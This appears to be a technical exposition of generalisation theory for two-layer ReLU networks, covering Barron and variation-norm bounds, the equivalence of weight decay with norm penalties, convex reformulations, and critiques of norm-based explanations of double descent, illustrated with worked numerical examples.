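### Approximating the target by sampling neurons

A small generalisation gap is useful only if the training error is also small. Networks of norm at most 0.001, for example, have a tiny gap because their outputs are all nearly zero. The argument therefore also needs a proof that some network of modest norm approximates the target well.

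The Barron norm makes this easy, because it already describes the target as an average over a distribution of neurons. E and colleagues write

f*(x) = average over w of a(w) relu(w·x),

where every w has l1 length 1 and the root mean square of a(w) equals the norm ‖f*‖. Draw m neurons at random from this distribution and average them. At each input, the sampled network's expected output is f*(x). If the inputs lie between −1 and 1, relu(w·x) is at most 1, so the variance of a single term is at most ‖f*‖² and the variance of the average is at most ‖f*‖²/m. The expected path norm of the sampled network is the mean of |a(w)|, which is at most ‖f*‖.

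One draw has to satisfy both requirements at once. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity reaches three times its mean with probability at most 1/3, and twice its mean with probability at most 1/2. These add up to less than 1, so at least one draw in six gives a network g with

expected (g(x) − f*(x))² ≤ 3‖f*‖²/m and path norm of g ≤ 2‖f*‖.

For ReLU networks, we can avoid the factors 3 and 2. In the equal-size form of the Barron norm, every neuron has the same size, so every draw has path norm ‖f*‖ (or a value as close to it as we like). We then only need a draw whose error is no worse than average, and that error is at most ‖f*‖²/m.

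The approximation error depends on the number of inputs only through ‖f*‖, as is typical of averages of independent samples. But when the norm is large, the network must be wide for the error bound to be small. Suppose f* takes values between 0 and 1 and has norm 10. The bound on the squared error is 3 at width 100, which is useless for a function with this range, and 0.0003 at width one million. Extra neurons thus improve the approximation, and the path norm of the approximating network stays below 20 however many there are.

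### The estimate for penalised training

E and colleagues combined the two ingredients in 2018. They train by minimising

training error + λ (path norm + 1),

where the training error here is half the average squared difference between prediction and label, and they clip the network's output to the range from 0 to 1. For labels without noise, their theorem assumes that

- the inputs lie between −1 and 1 and f* takes values between 0 and 1,
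- f* has a finite Barron norm,
- λ is at least λ_n = 4√(2 ln(2d)/n),
- training finds a global minimum of the penalised error.

Call the trained network f̂, and let P(f) be the path norm of the weights of a network f. Leaving out terms of order √(ln(n)/n), the proof is a chain of four inequalities:

test error of f̂ ≤ training error of f̂ + λ(P(f̂) + 1)
≤ training error of g + λ(P(g) + 1)
≤ test error of g + 2λ(P(g) + 1)
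≤ 3‖f*‖²/(2m) + 2λ(2‖f*‖ + 1).

The first line follows from the bound on the gap, because λ is at least λ_n and so the penalty on f̂ is at least as large as its possible gap. The second holds because f̂ minimises the penalised error, so the sampled network g cannot have a smaller one. The third applies the gap bound to g, and the last uses the two properties of g. The proof does not depend on the path that training takes or the neurons that it finds.

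With λ = λ_n, and with 1 in place of ‖f*‖ in the second term if ‖f*‖ is smaller, the expected squared distance between f̂ and f* is of order

‖f*‖²/m + ‖f*‖ √(ln(d)/n),

again up to logarithmic factors in n. The first term shrinks as the network widens and the second does not involve m. Once m exceeds √n, further width makes little difference to the rate at which the bound falls.

An earlier estimate, which counts parameters, does eventually grow with the number of neurons, m. E and colleagues quote it as 1/m + md ln(n)/n, where d is the number of inputs and n the number of examples. With a million examples, 100 inputs and all constants set to 1, the sum is smallest at about 27 neurons and rises past 1 at about 720. This estimate implies that one should stop adding neurons well before there are as many parameters as examples.

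The newer theorem has the right kind of dependence on width, but its bound is not numerically useful at this scale. For d = 100 and n = 1,000,000, λ_n is about 0.013. If ‖f*‖ = 10, the term 2λ_n(2‖f*‖ + 1) is about 0.55, which corresponds to a squared error of 1.1, while always predicting ½ gives a squared error of at most 0.25. For a target of norm 1, the term corresponds to a squared error of about 0.16. Better constants would help, but the guarantee would still need many more examples than a practitioner would expect.

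A noisy label can be arbitrarily large, so the squared loss has no upper limit, but the theorem about the generalisation gap requires one. E and colleagues therefore cap the loss at B²/2, where B grows like ln(n), and assume that large noise values are at least as rare as for a Gaussian distribution, up to constants. Very few examples then reach the cap, so capping changes the expected loss by at most a constant divided by √n. Because the capped loss changes by at most B times the change in the prediction, they also multiply the penalty by B. The final estimate still bounds the distance from f* and has the same form as before, with extra factors of B and B².

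### Bounds before and after training

The argument has produced two kinds of bound, which E and colleagues distinguish with terms from numerical analysis. An a posteriori bound depends on the computed solution, here through the path norm of the trained weights, while an a priori bound depends on the true solution, here through the norm of f*.

The a posteriori bound applies to any network, whatever algorithm produced it. After training, one adds up the sizes of the network's neurons to obtain a limit on the generalisation gap. The random-label experiment showed that a quantity of this kind was needed. However, the bound does not explain why training produced a small norm, and it is vacuous when the norm is too large, as it often is in networks trained without a penalty.

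An a priori bound explains more, because it predicts good performance from a property of the task. If the target has a small norm and training penalises the norm, the network will predict well at any sufficiently large width. But this explanation needs more assumptions. Nobody knows ‖f*‖ for a real dataset, so the bound can't be used to certify a particular network. It also assumes that training finds the global minimum, which may not be feasible. Neyshabur and colleagues show that, under standard conjectures about computational hardness, no efficient algorithm can learn every two-layer network whose norm grows faster than the number of inputs. This is a worst-case result, and particular targets may be much easier to learn.

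The two bounds also have different implications for random labels. Suppose a coin toss sets each label to 0 or 1. The expected label is then ½ at every input, so f* is constant and has a Barron norm of at most ½. The a priori theorem therefore guarantees that, given enough examples, a sufficiently penalised network predicts values close to ½ and does not memorise the labels. The theorem does not cover the networks that did memorise random labels, because they had no penalty or one too weak to prevent it. The a posteriori bound does cover them, but it can allow for their large generalisation gap only if their norm is large. E and colleagues call the need for an explicit penalty the most unsatisfactory aspect of their result, because practitioners commonly train without one.

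### Other activations and heavier noise

The first step of the derivation rescaled each neuron, which is not possible for sigmoid or tanh units. Li, Ma and Wu (2020), in *Complexity Measures for Neural Networks with General Activation Functions Using Path-based Norms*, instead replace each unit with a small ReLU network that approximates the activation function. The bound keeps the same form, except that the size of a neuron becomes |a_k| (‖v_k‖₁ + |b_k| + 1) and the result is multiplied by a constant that depends on how much the activation bends. This constant is 1 for ReLU, 1.5 for the sigmoid, about 2.7 for GELU and 5 for tanh. The method works only for activations that approach straight lines at both ends, as the common ones do. Li, Ma and Wu also extend the sampling argument and the a priori estimate for noiseless labels.

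The added 1 can make the bound depend on width again. Lei and Xie point out that theorists often set every output weight to 1/√m in size, so the absolute output weights add up to √m. Their a posteriori bound avoids this term for any activation whose slope is bounded. It replaces the size of each neuron with |a_k| ‖w_k − w_k⁰‖, where w_k⁰ is the neuron's starting value, so only movement during training counts. A separate term covers the neurons' outputs at their starting values, and it does not increase with width under a common random initialisation. Subtracting the starting value rules out rescaling, even for ReLU, so Lei and Xie group the neurons by how far they have moved and bound each group separately. This introduces a factor that is logarithmic in the width. Their lower bound shows that the result is tight up to logarithmic factors. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular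 Addition* (2025) also derives bounds that do not depend on width, for two-layer networks of sine units.

Liu and colleagues (2024) extended a priori bounds to sub-exponential noise, whose tails can decay exponentially in the size of the noise, whereas Gaussian tails decay exponentially in its square. Li and colleagues (2026) analyse penalised networks whose units compute relu(z)^s for a whole number s, and their path norm raises the length of the input weights to the same power. They assume noise with tails no heavier than Gaussian, which extends an earlier method that required bounded or exactly Gaussian noise. Their guarantee holds for every width above a threshold that depends on the number of examples. For sufficiently smooth targets, its rate matches the best possible for the corresponding Barron space, up to a logarithmic factor.

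## How does weight decay come to penalise the variation norm?

The theorem of E and colleagues requires a penalty on the l1 path norm, but practitioners seldom add one. Instead, they use weight decay, which penalises the sum of squared weights. For ReLU networks, this has the same effect as penalising the scaled variation norm, the version that uses the Euclidean length of w_k.

### Balancing the two layers

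Multiplying w_k by a positive number c and dividing a_k by c does not change the function, but it does change the sum of squares. Take a neuron with a = 8 and ‖w‖ = 2. These weights all give the same function:

| a | ‖w‖ | Product, a‖w‖ | Half the sum of squares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 1 | 16 | 128.5 |
| 8 | 2 | 16 | 34 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 2 | 8 | 16 | 34 |

Half the sum of squares never falls below the product. Since (|a| − ‖w‖)² cannot be negative,

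½(a² + ‖w‖²) ≥ |a| ‖w‖,

with equality only when |a| = ‖w‖. The factor that balances a neuron is c = √(|a|/‖w‖), which is 2 for the neuron above.

Now compare two objectives for a network of some fixed width:

weight decay: training error + (λ/2) Σ_k (a_k² + ‖w_k‖²)
scaled variation: training error + λ Σ_k |a_k| ‖w_k‖.

The first objective, which uses weight decay, is never smaller than the second, and the two are equal exactly when every neuron is balanced. Balancing a minimiser of the second objective changes neither its function nor its value, so both objectives have the same minimum. Every minimiser of the first must therefore be balanced, and it also minimises the second. Wang and Lin prove this for every width, and note that Neyshabur and colleagues, among others, had made similar observations. The two objectives lead to the same functions but not the same weights. For example, a neuron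 with a = 8 and ‖w‖ = 2 can appear in a minimiser of the second objective but not of the first.

The equivalence requires a penalty on both layers. If the constants are λ₁ for the output weights and λ₂ for the input weights, minimising over c leaves a penalty of √(λ₁λ₂) |a| ‖w‖. Setting either constant to zero removes the penalty, because shrinking the penalised layer and enlarging the other to compensate can make it arbitrarily small. If weight decay excludes the offsets, the penalty becomes |a_k| ‖v_k‖ instead of |a_k| ‖w_k‖, by the same argument.

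The argument also relies on the ReLU. If a unit computes relu(z)^s instead, scaling its input weights by c scales its output by c^s. Parhi and Nowak (2020), in *Banach Space Representer Theorems for Neural Networks and Ridge Splines*, restore the equivalence for such units by penalising a² + ‖v‖^(2s) instead of a² + ‖v‖².

### Training from a balanced start

Two objectives with the same minima can still lead training along different paths. Wang and Lin show that if every neuron starts out balanced, these two objectives give the same path under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

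Moving a factor between a and w changes neither the training error nor the penalty λ|a|‖w‖. Under the scaled variation objective, a² and ‖w‖² therefore change at the same rate, so a neuron that starts balanced, with |a| = ‖w‖, stays balanced. For such a neuron, the penalty has slope λa with respect to a and λw with respect to w, the same slopes as the weight-decay penalty. The two flows therefore have the same velocity at every moment.

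The two flows differ when training starts from unbalanced weights. The neuron with a = 8 and ‖w‖ = 2 has a² − ‖w‖² = 60. Under the scaled variation objective this difference stays at 60 throughout training, while under weight decay it shrinks in proportion to e^(−2λt), where t is training time. Common random initialisations are not balanced, and steps of finite size disturb the balance slightly, so the result holds only approximately in practice. It also does not show that either flow reaches a global minimum.

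### From squared weights to a group lasso

Ridge regression is least squares with a penalty on the squared coefficients. It shrinks every coefficient but rarely makes any exactly zero. The lasso penalises the coefficients' absolute values instead, and usually sets many coefficients to zero. The group lasso penalises the sum of the Euclidean norms of groups of coefficients, which tends to remove whole groups at once. Wang and Lin use the phrase "ridge–lasso duality" because the same network problem can be written in either form. Weight decay is the ridge form, and the lasso form comes from the geometry of the training inputs.

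Each training input x_i defines a hyperplane v·x_i + b = 0 in the space of weights (v, b). A neuron is on at x_i if its weights lie on one side of the hyperplane and off if they lie on the other. The n hyperplanes cut the weight space into at most 2n^d regions. Within each region, the neuron is on for a fixed subset of the training inputs, so its outputs on the training data are linear in its weights.

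For three points on a line, at x = −1, 1 and 3, the weight space is a plane, and the lines b = v, b = −v and b = −3v cut it into six sectors. The sectors correspond to neurons that are on at none of the points, all of them, the rightmost one, the rightmost two, the leftmost one, or the leftmost two.

Consider two neurons with output weight 1 in the sector where only the points 1 and 3 switch them on:

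relu(4x + 3) + relu(4x − 3).

At the three points, this sum equals 0, 8 and 24. The single neuron relu(8x) takes the same values, and its we“pair” (8, 0) is the sum of (4, 3) and (4, −3). Those two pairs each have length 5, while (8, 0) has length 8, so merging the two neurons lowers the norm from 10 to 8 without affecting the fit. The merger does change the function between the training points. For example, its value at x = 0 falls from 3 to 0.

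By the triangle inequality, merging two neurons in the same region reduces the penalty whenever their output weights have the same sign and their input weights w_k are not parallel. At an optimum, therefore, neurons that share a region and an output sign must have parallel w_k. This conclusion depends on penalising the offsets. If we count only |v|, the two neurons have size 4 each and the merged one has size 8, so merging saves nothing.

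For each combination j of a region and an output sign, Wang and Lin add up the neurons' weights:

β_j = sum of |a_k| w_k over the neurons in group j.

Let s_j be the output sign, and let D_ij be 1 if the neurons in group j are on at x_i and 0 otherwise. The network's prediction at a training input is then

f(x_i) = Σ_j s_j D_ij β_j·(x_i, 1),

which is linear in the β_j. At an optimum the scaled variation norm equals Σ_j ‖β_j‖, because the lengths of parallel vectors add up exactly. The objective has become least squares with a group lasso penalty. In the example there are 12 groups, each with a slope and an offset, and so 24 coefficients for three data points.

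The number of groups depends on the training inputs, not on the width, and it can be enormous. For 1,000 examples with 10 inputs each, 2n^d is 2 × 10³⁰. But Wang and Lin's error bound uses the logarithm of this number, which is about 70.

### A solution with fewer neurons than examples

The equivalence so far applies to the norm of the weights at a fixed width, but the variation norm allows any width. To connect the two, we need to know how many neurons the best function requires.

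Suppose an optimal network has more neurons than the n training examples. Each neuron contributes a list of n numbers to the predictions on the training data. More than n such lists must be linearly dependent, so there are multipliers c_k, not all zero, for which the lists multiplied by c_k add up to zero. If we multiply each output weight by 1 − t c_k, the training predictions stay the same for every t. Until one of these factors reaches zero, the norm is linear in t. It must therefore be constant, because otherwise a small positive or negative t would reduce it and the network would not be optimal. So we can move t away from zero until one of the factors reaches zero, and delete that neuron. Repeating this leaves an equally good network with at most n neurons.

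*Optimal Sets and Solution Paths of ReLU Networks* (Mishkin and Pilanci, 2023) turns this argument into a pruning algorithm. When the algorithm starts from an optimal penalised network, its running time grows as the cube of the number of examples. It stops at a minimal network, meaning that no optimal network uses only some of its groups.

Parhi and Nowak had proved a stronger statement in 2020, known as a representer theorem. They minimise the misfit plus λ times the seminorm ‖f‖_R over all functions with a finite seminorm, and show that one minimiser is a ReLU network with at most n − (d + 1) neurons plus a linear function β·x + c, which the seminorm does not penalise. For three data points with one-dimensional inputs, this means at most one neuron plus a straight line. The proof is harder than the pruning argument because it must first establish that a minimiser exists, even though folds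 may lie arbitrarily far from the data.

It follows that once the width reaches n − (d + 1), training to a global minimum with weight decay also minimises misfit plus λ‖f‖_R over all functions, provided the network has a skip connection and the penalty excludes the skip connection's weights and the offsets. Widening the network further cannot lower the minimum. Parhi and Nowak add that a global minimiser at one width remains one at any larger width. This requires the smaller width to be large enough, since a single neuron cannot in general fit as well as a hundred.

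### The convex reformulation

Pilanci and Ergen (2020), in *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers*, go further and rewrite the whole training problem as a convex one, in which every local minimum is global. Their program has the group lasso form above, but also requires each β_j to lie in its own region of weight space. Without that constraint, a group's coefficients could produce predictions that no ReLU neuron with those weights would make.

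A solution of the convex program converts into a network. Each non-zero β_j becomes one neuron with input weights β_j/√‖β_j‖ and output weight √‖β_j‖, negated for the negative groups. These neurons are already balanced. Pilanci and Ergen prove that the program and the weight-decay problem have the same minimum once the width reaches a threshold that is at most n + 1. Wang and Lin's version is weaker, because it only describes the optimum without giving a way to compute it, but it holds at every width.

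The time needed to solve the program exactly is polynomial in the number of examples n for a fixed number of inputs, and exponential in the number of inputs. For 1,000 examples with 10 inputs, Pilanci and Ergen's bound is of order 10⁶⁶ operations, so they also solve smaller versions that use only a sample of the regions.

In one experiment they fitted five points on a line. With 8 neurons, stochastic gradient descent got stuck in local minima, but more of its ten runs reached the optimum as the width increased to 15 and then 50. In another, they trained on 106 CIFAR-10 images from two classes. The sampled program that included the regions found by gradient descent reached a lower objective than gradient descent itself (0.0022 against 0.0042) and a higher test accuracy (66.8% against 62.8%). Two other ways of sampling the regions also gave a lower objective than gradient descent, 0.0032, but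 their test accuracy was about 60%. The experiment is small, but it shows that a lower objective does not always bring higher test accuracy.

### Is the fitted network effectively small?

The theorems support only the claim that some optimal network is small, and Parhi and Nowak caution that non-sparse solutions may also exist. Pilanci and Ergen go further and conclude that the fitted model is "parsimonious" and that this helps it generalise.

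We can see this by comparing three functions that fit the data points (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 3) exactly. All three are zero up to x = 1 and have slope 2 from x = 2 onwards.

| Between x = 1 and x = 2 | Norm, offsets free | Norm, offsets penalised | Value at x = 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One fold, at 1.5 | 2 | 3.61 | 0 |
| Two folds, at 1 and 2 | 2 | 3.65 | 0.5 |
| The parabola (x − 1)² | 2 | 3.62 | 0.25 |

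If the offsets are not penalised, the norm is the total bending, which is 2 in every case. The penalty is therefore the same for the first function, which needs one neuron, as for the third, which needs infinitely many. These functions also make different predictions between the training points, so more than one function can have the smallest norm.

Penalising the offsets leaves exactly one function that fits the data with the smallest norm, as Boursier and Flammarion (2023) prove in *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity* for networks with one input and a free linear term. This function has at most n − 1 folds. It also has the fewest folds of any function that fits the data, provided that the line joining the points never keeps bending the same way across six or more consecutive points. They also trained networks of 200 neurons with weight decay on a small one-dimensional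 dataset. With the offsets penalised, the final function had two folds, the fewest that could fit the data. Without that penalty, the folds were scattered. They say that the benefit of few folds for generalisation "remains unclear", since the usual bounds depend on the norm and not on the number of neurons.

A network that computes a function with few folds may still have many active neurons. Wang and Lin note that weight decay does not set individual weights to zero, so a wide network can remain overparametrised, with many parallel neurons in the same group. They write that the scaled variation norm favours the "most symmetric (yet not parsimonious)" representation. I think "favours" is too strong, because splitting a balanced neuron into smaller balanced copies changes neither the norm nor the sum of squares. Whether training produces the single neuron or the copies must therefore depend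 on the initialisation and the algorithm.

A different penalty would remove the copies. In *Global Minimizers of $\ell^p$-Regularized Objectives Yield the Sparsest ReLU Neural Networks*, Nakhleh and Nowak (2025) study networks that fit the data exactly while minimising the sum of the neurons' sizes raised to a power p below 1. With p = ½, the penalty is about 1.41 for one neuron of size 2 and 2 for two neurons of size 1, so splitting a neuron increases the penalty. For one input, they prove that every minimiser has at most n − 2 active neurons and the smallest possible total bending. If p is small enough, the minimiser also has the fewest neurons of any network that fits the data. For several inputs, a small enough p gives the fewest non-zero input weights and offsets. These results concern global minimisers of a non-convex objective, which training may not find.

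Wang and Lin object that the representer theorem covers only the underparametrised regime, because its networks have fewer neurons than there are examples. This is true only if one counts neurons rather than parameters. With 1,000 examples and 10 inputs, the theorem allows 989 neurons, which have nearly 12,000 parameters. The theorem also holds for any labels, including random ones, so its limit on the number of neurons cannot explain why a network trained on true labels generalises better than one trained on random labels.

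## What happens to the error as a norm-penalised network gets wider?

Weight decay and a penalty on the scaled variation norm lead to the same functions, so a theorem about that penalty also covers weight decay if training finds a global minimum. Wang and Lin prove such a theorem for networks of every width. As the network widens, their bound on its error falls, rises and falls again. They offer this to explain double descent, in which measured test error follows the same pattern.

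### A bound for every width

The network minimises half the average squared error plus λ times its scaled variation norm. Wang and Lin assume that

- the inputs are independent draws from one distribution and have length at most 1,
- f* has a finite variation norm ‖f*‖, in the convention that leaves the offsets free,
- the noise is Gaussian with variance σ² and independent of the inputs.

They choose λ according to the noise level and the width. For large enough n, any global minimiser f̂ then satisfies, with high probability,

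expected (f̂(x) − f*(x))² ≤ C [ ‖f*‖² m^(−(d+3)/d) + (σ² + ‖f*‖²) min( md log n / n , √(d log n / n) ) ].

The constant C does not depend on m or n, but it may depend on d, σ and the limit placed on ‖f*‖.

The first term is the approximation error, which measures how closely a network of width m can match f* while its norm stays below 6‖f*‖. It falls faster than the 1/m rate for randomly drawn neurons, because carefully chosen neurons cover the possible directions more evenly. With six inputs the exponent is 1.5, so at 100 neurons the factor is 0.001 instead of 0.01. The advantage shrinks as d grows, because the exponent approaches 1.

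The second term is the estimation error, which comes from learning from a limited number of noisy labels. It grows in proportion to the width up to about √(n/(d log n)) neurons, then stays constant. The bound of E and colleagues for the l1 path norm also has a term that does not depend on width, but no part of it grows with width.

### Why narrow and wide networks need different proofs

Both proofs compare f̂ with a network g of the same width that approximates f* well. Let V(f) be the scaled variation norm of the weights of f, and let ε_i be the noise in label i. Since f̂ minimises the penalised error,

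½ avg (f̂ − f*)² ≤ ½ avg (g − f*)² + λ(V(g) − V(f̂)) + (1/n) Σ_i ε_i (f̂(x_i) − g(x_i)),

where "avg" is the average over the training inputs. The last term is large if f̂ has fitted the noise, and the two proofs differ in how they control it.

For wide networks, Wang and Lin use the group lasso form, in which f̂ − g is a sum over groups of neurons. The noise term is then at most the total size of this difference times the best match between any one group and the noise. There are at most 4n^d groups, whatever the width. The largest of that many roughly Gaussian quantities grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number, so the best match is of order σ√(d log n / n). If λ exceeds this level, fitting noise increases the penalty by more than it improves the fit, so the noise term drops out and leaves an error of order λ‖f*‖.

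This argument gives a loose bound for a network with three neurons, which can use at most three of the groups. For narrow networks, Wang and Lin therefore estimate how many networks a collection needs so that every network of width m and norm at most 1 is close to one of them. Such a network has roughly md weights, so the logarithm of this number is of order md log n, and the estimation error is of order md log n / n. This is a refined form of parameter counting, so the bound becomes useless as the network widens.

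The two estimates cross at m = √(n/(d log n)), and the theorem uses the smaller one on each side.

The inequality above concerns only the training inputs. To extend the wide-network result to new inputs, Wang and Lin first show that the penalty keeps V(f̂) below 32‖f*‖. They then show that averages over the training inputs are close to expected values for all functions of limited norm. The bound on V(f̂) requires a minimum width, because a very narrow network may approximate f* so poorly that the penalty no longer guarantees a small norm.

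### How the bound acquires two valleys

Wang and Lin illustrate the theorem with 1,000 examples, six inputs and a signal as strong as the noise, meaning that ‖f*‖² = σ². If we set both of these and the constant C to 1, the bound becomes

m^(−1.5) + 2 min(0.0414m, 0.204).

The last column of the table shows what happens if we use the wide-network estimate at every width.

| Width | Approximation term | Estimation term | Bound | Bound with the wide-network estimate throughout |
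| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.083 | 1.083 | 1.407 |
| 2 | 0.354 | 0.166 | 0.519 | 0.761 |
| 3 | 0.192 | 0.249 | 0.441 | 0.600 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.332 | 0.457 | 0.532 |
| 5 | 0.089 | 0.407 | 0.497 | 0.497 |
| 10 | 0.032 | 0.407 | 0.439 | 0.439 |
| 125 | 0.001 | 0.407 | 0.408 | 0.408 |

Wang and Lin's formula for the first valley, (n/(d log n))^(d/(2d+3)), puts it at a width of 3.6. The exact minimum is at 3.2, and the bound is about 0.44 at both widths. The bound peaks at about 0.50 at a width of 4.9, then falls towards a limit of 0.41, so the second valley is lower than the first. It is also much easier to reach, because only networks with three or four neurons come near the first minimum, while every width from 10 upwards gives a bound below it. Wang and Lin see this as a practical advantage of wide networks, since nobody has to search for the right width.

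Which valley is lower depends on the sample size. With 10,000 examples and everything else unchanged, the first valley is at about 0.131 and the limit at 0.149, so the narrow network has the smaller bound. This is always true for large enough samples, because the first valley falls as n^(−(d+3)/(2d+3)), up to logarithms, and the second only as n^(−1/2). With many inputs the two rates are nearly equal, and the wide network has the smaller bound if ‖f*‖²/σ² exceeds about 1/3. These comparisons assume that the two estimates have the same constant, which the theorem does not establish.

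### Does the error itself have a peak?

Wang and Lin's theorem bounds the error from above, and an upper bound can peak while the error itself falls steadily. The theorem is therefore too weak to support their claim that the theory is the first complete explanation of double descent beyond linear and kernel-type methods.

Their results explain the peak. One of their theorems bounds the error at the training inputs using a single λ for all widths. This bound has the shape of the last column of the table and never rises. The combined bound is lower for narrow networks because function counting gives a sharper estimate there. It rises as that advantage shrinks and peaks where the advantage is gone. The proof does not show that a network of five neurons predicts worse than one of three.

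The bound's peak, at 4.9 neurons, is also in the wrong place for double descent. With six inputs, a network of that width has about 39 parameters, and it would need 125 neurons to have as many parameters as the 1,000 examples. Double descent usually peaks near that point, as it did in the MNIST experiment of Belkin and colleagues once they allowed for the ten outputs. The bound has no peak at 125 neurons and is almost at its limit there. More data widens the gap. With a million examples, the bound peaks at about 110 neurons, while parameters and examples are equal at 125,000 neurons.

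The peak usually occurs because a model with only just enough freedom to fit every label needs very large weights to fit the noise. That cause is also absent here, because a penalty tuned to the noise level prevents the network from fitting every label.

Wang and Lin also argue that the double descent they find is intrinsic and that optimal regularisation cannot remove it, although other researchers had shown that optimal regularisation removes double descent in linear and random-feature models. In the results for those models, "optimal" refers to the penalty that gives the lowest test error, whereas in Wang and Lin's theorem it refers to the penalty that gives the best rate in the proof. A different penalty might give a lower error with no peak.

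Setting the constants to 1 also makes the example look closer to a usable guarantee than it is. In the proof for wide networks, λ is 8σ√((4+d) log n / n), which is about 2.1 here. If f* is zero at the origin, adding a neuron of size s to the zero network lowers the squared-error part of the objective by at most about 1.7s but raises the penalty by 2.1s, so the best penalised network is zero at every width. The estimation part of the bound is 24λ‖f*‖, or about 50, whereas always predicting zero gives a squared error of at most 1. That term falls to 1 only at about 5.7 million training examples.

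The flat part of the curve is better supported. An upper bound is enough to show that estimation error stops growing with width, and the proof gives one for any global minimiser.

### Error plotted against the norm

Wang and colleagues study the true shape of the error curve in models simple enough for nearly exact formulas. These are linear regression and random-feature models, which are two-layer networks whose input weights stay at their random starting values, so training adjusts only the p output weights. In their main experiment they keep 100 training examples, vary p, and record the squared Euclidean norm of the output weights and the squared distance from the target.

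Take the fit with no penalty, choosing the output weights of smallest norm when more than one choice fits every label. When p exceeds the number of examples n, its squared norm is close to

K p/(p − n),

where K depends on the examples, the target and the noise level but not on p. With n = 100, the squared norm is 11K at 110 features, 2K at 200 and 1.11K at 1,000. It grows without limit as p approaches n from either side, which is why the ordinary error curve peaks there. As p increases beyond n, the norm and the error fall together along a straight line,

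error = λ_n × (squared norm) + constant,

whose slope λ_n and constant do not depend on p.

As p grows towards n, the norm therefore increases, and the error plotted against it traces the classical U-shape. Once p exceeds n, the norm shrinks again and the error falls along the line, so the plot shows no double descent. But a norm that occurs on both sides of p = n has two different errors, and in the random-feature experiments the overparametrised model had the lower one.

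The norm of these models therefore does not determine their error on its own. This is probably because the norm limits how much noise a model can fit but does not determine how well its features can express the target. At the same norm, a model with 500 features can approximate the target better than a model with 50. The theorems for penalised networks account for this with a separate approximation term, which depends on both width and the norm of f*.

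Wang and colleagues write that the overparametrised solution is consistently better at equal norm, but one of their formulas, for linear regression on uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, gives the opposite order. Suppose the true coefficients β* have squared norm 10, the noise variance is 1 and there are 500 inputs. A least-squares fit to 750 examples and a minimum-norm fit to 400 examples both have a squared norm of 12. The least-squares fit, which is underparametrised, has an error of 2, and the minimum-norm fit has an error of 6.

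The difference in data explains at most part of this, because the same two errors arise at 400 and 750 inputs when both cases use 600 examples. Here each additional input adds another true coefficient to learn, whereas in the random-feature experiment the target stays the same and additional features only help to express it. So which model does better at equal norm depends on what the additional parameters do.

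A penalty can even reverse the relation between norm and error. For the same kind of linear regression, Wang and colleagues show that the ridge penalty with the lowest error gives

error = ‖β*‖² − (squared norm of the fitted coefficients).

With ‖β*‖² = 10, a fit of squared norm 4 has an error of 6, and a fit of squared norm 8 has an error of 2. The best penalty shrinks the coefficients heavily when the data are poor, so a larger norm is a sign that the fit has recovered more of the target.

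These results concern a kernel norm, not the variation norm, but they are a reason to avoid treating any norm as a replacement for the horizontal axis of the old U-shaped curve. The norm bounds limit the generalisation gap, but two models with the same bound can still differ in training error and in distance from f*.

### Shrinkage as an explanation of the peak

An upper and a lower bound together can prove that the error has a peak, which an upper bound alone cannot. Yu (2025), in *The Mathematical Theory of Double Descent as Shrinkage, not Overfitting*, uses both bounds for penalised networks of any depth. With two layers, the penalty is the scaled variation norm.

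The lower bound rests on a simple observation. Multiply all the output weights of the trained network by a number close to 1. At a minimum, even a local one, this cannot change the objective to first order, so

(1/n) Σ_i (y_i − f̂(x_i)) f̂(x_i) = λ V(f̂).

Without a penalty, the right-hand side would be zero. With one, the residuals stay positively correlated with the network's output, which means that the output is systematically too small. Now split each residual into f*(x_i) − f̂(x_i) and the noise ε_i. Let N be the best match that a single neuron of size 1 can achieve with the noise. If the inputs have length at most 1, counting the extra coordinate for the offset, then either f̂ is zero or

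root-mean-square distance from f* at the training inputs ≥ λ − N.

A penalty well above the noise level therefore guarantees an error, and a larger penalty guarantees a larger one.

Yu combines this with a particular schedule for λ. The sharper theorem for narrow networks requires a penalty of at least order σ times the number of weights times log n / n. The schedule raises λ with the width until this product reaches order σ, which happens at a little over 20 neurons for six inputs and 1,000 examples. For wider two-layer networks, λ drops to order √(log n / n). Just before the drop, the error at the training inputs stays above a fixed level, however many examples there are. In the valley at smaller widths and on the plateau at much larger widths, this error tends to zero as the sample grows. The error therefore peaks between them, and the height of the peak relative to the plateau increases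 without limit. To prove the same for new inputs, Yu adds a condition on the signal-to-noise ratio.

The proof has a gap. Yu measures the noise by its root mean square instead of by N, and bounds the squared length of the noise vector as if it did not grow with the number of examples, n. The squared length is about nσ², so the root mean square stays near σ, and the proof as written does not show that the prescribed penalty exceeds the noise at every width. For two-layer networks, using N fixes this step, because N is of order σ√(d log n / n) and a penalty of the same order can exceed it. The upper bound then follows from Wang and Lin's argument, and the lower bound takes the form given above.

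The mechanism in the repaired argument is real, but the schedule for λ creates it. The error rises because λ rises, and falls because the schedule then cuts λ. Yu notes that the fitted network may be exactly zero at the peak, in which case the error there is that of predicting zero everywhere.

Yu also argues that no single λ can avoid the rise. Once the number of weights exceeds about n^(3/4), a penalty large enough for the narrow-network theorem keeps a wide network's error from reaching its plateau. But a practitioner does not need to satisfy that theorem. The smaller penalty already has a guarantee for the error at the training inputs at every width, as Yu acknowledges, and that guarantee only improves as the network widens. Yu does not claim that a peak would remain if λ were tuned separately at each width to minimise the error, or that shrinkage explains the double descent of networks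 trained without a penalty.

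## How does the guarantee depend on the input dimension?

The norm bounds hold at any width, but they can depend on the input dimension d through their exponents, their constants and, less visibly, the norm of the target. Many methods for learning a function work poorly when d is large, a problem known as the curse of dimensionality.

Suppose we know only that f* changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. To predict f*(x), we then need a training example near x. On the interval from 0 to 1, a grid of ten points is enough to put an example within 0.05 of every input. A grid with the same spacing needs a million points for six inputs and 10¹⁰⁰ for 100 inputs. Cleverer methods do not avoid the problem. For functions with α bounded derivatives, the minimax rate, which is the fastest worst-case fall in squared error that any method can achieve, is

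n^(−2α/(2α+d)).

With α = 1 and 100 input dimensions, the exponent is about 0.02, so reducing the squared error to a tenth takes 10⁵¹ times as many examples.

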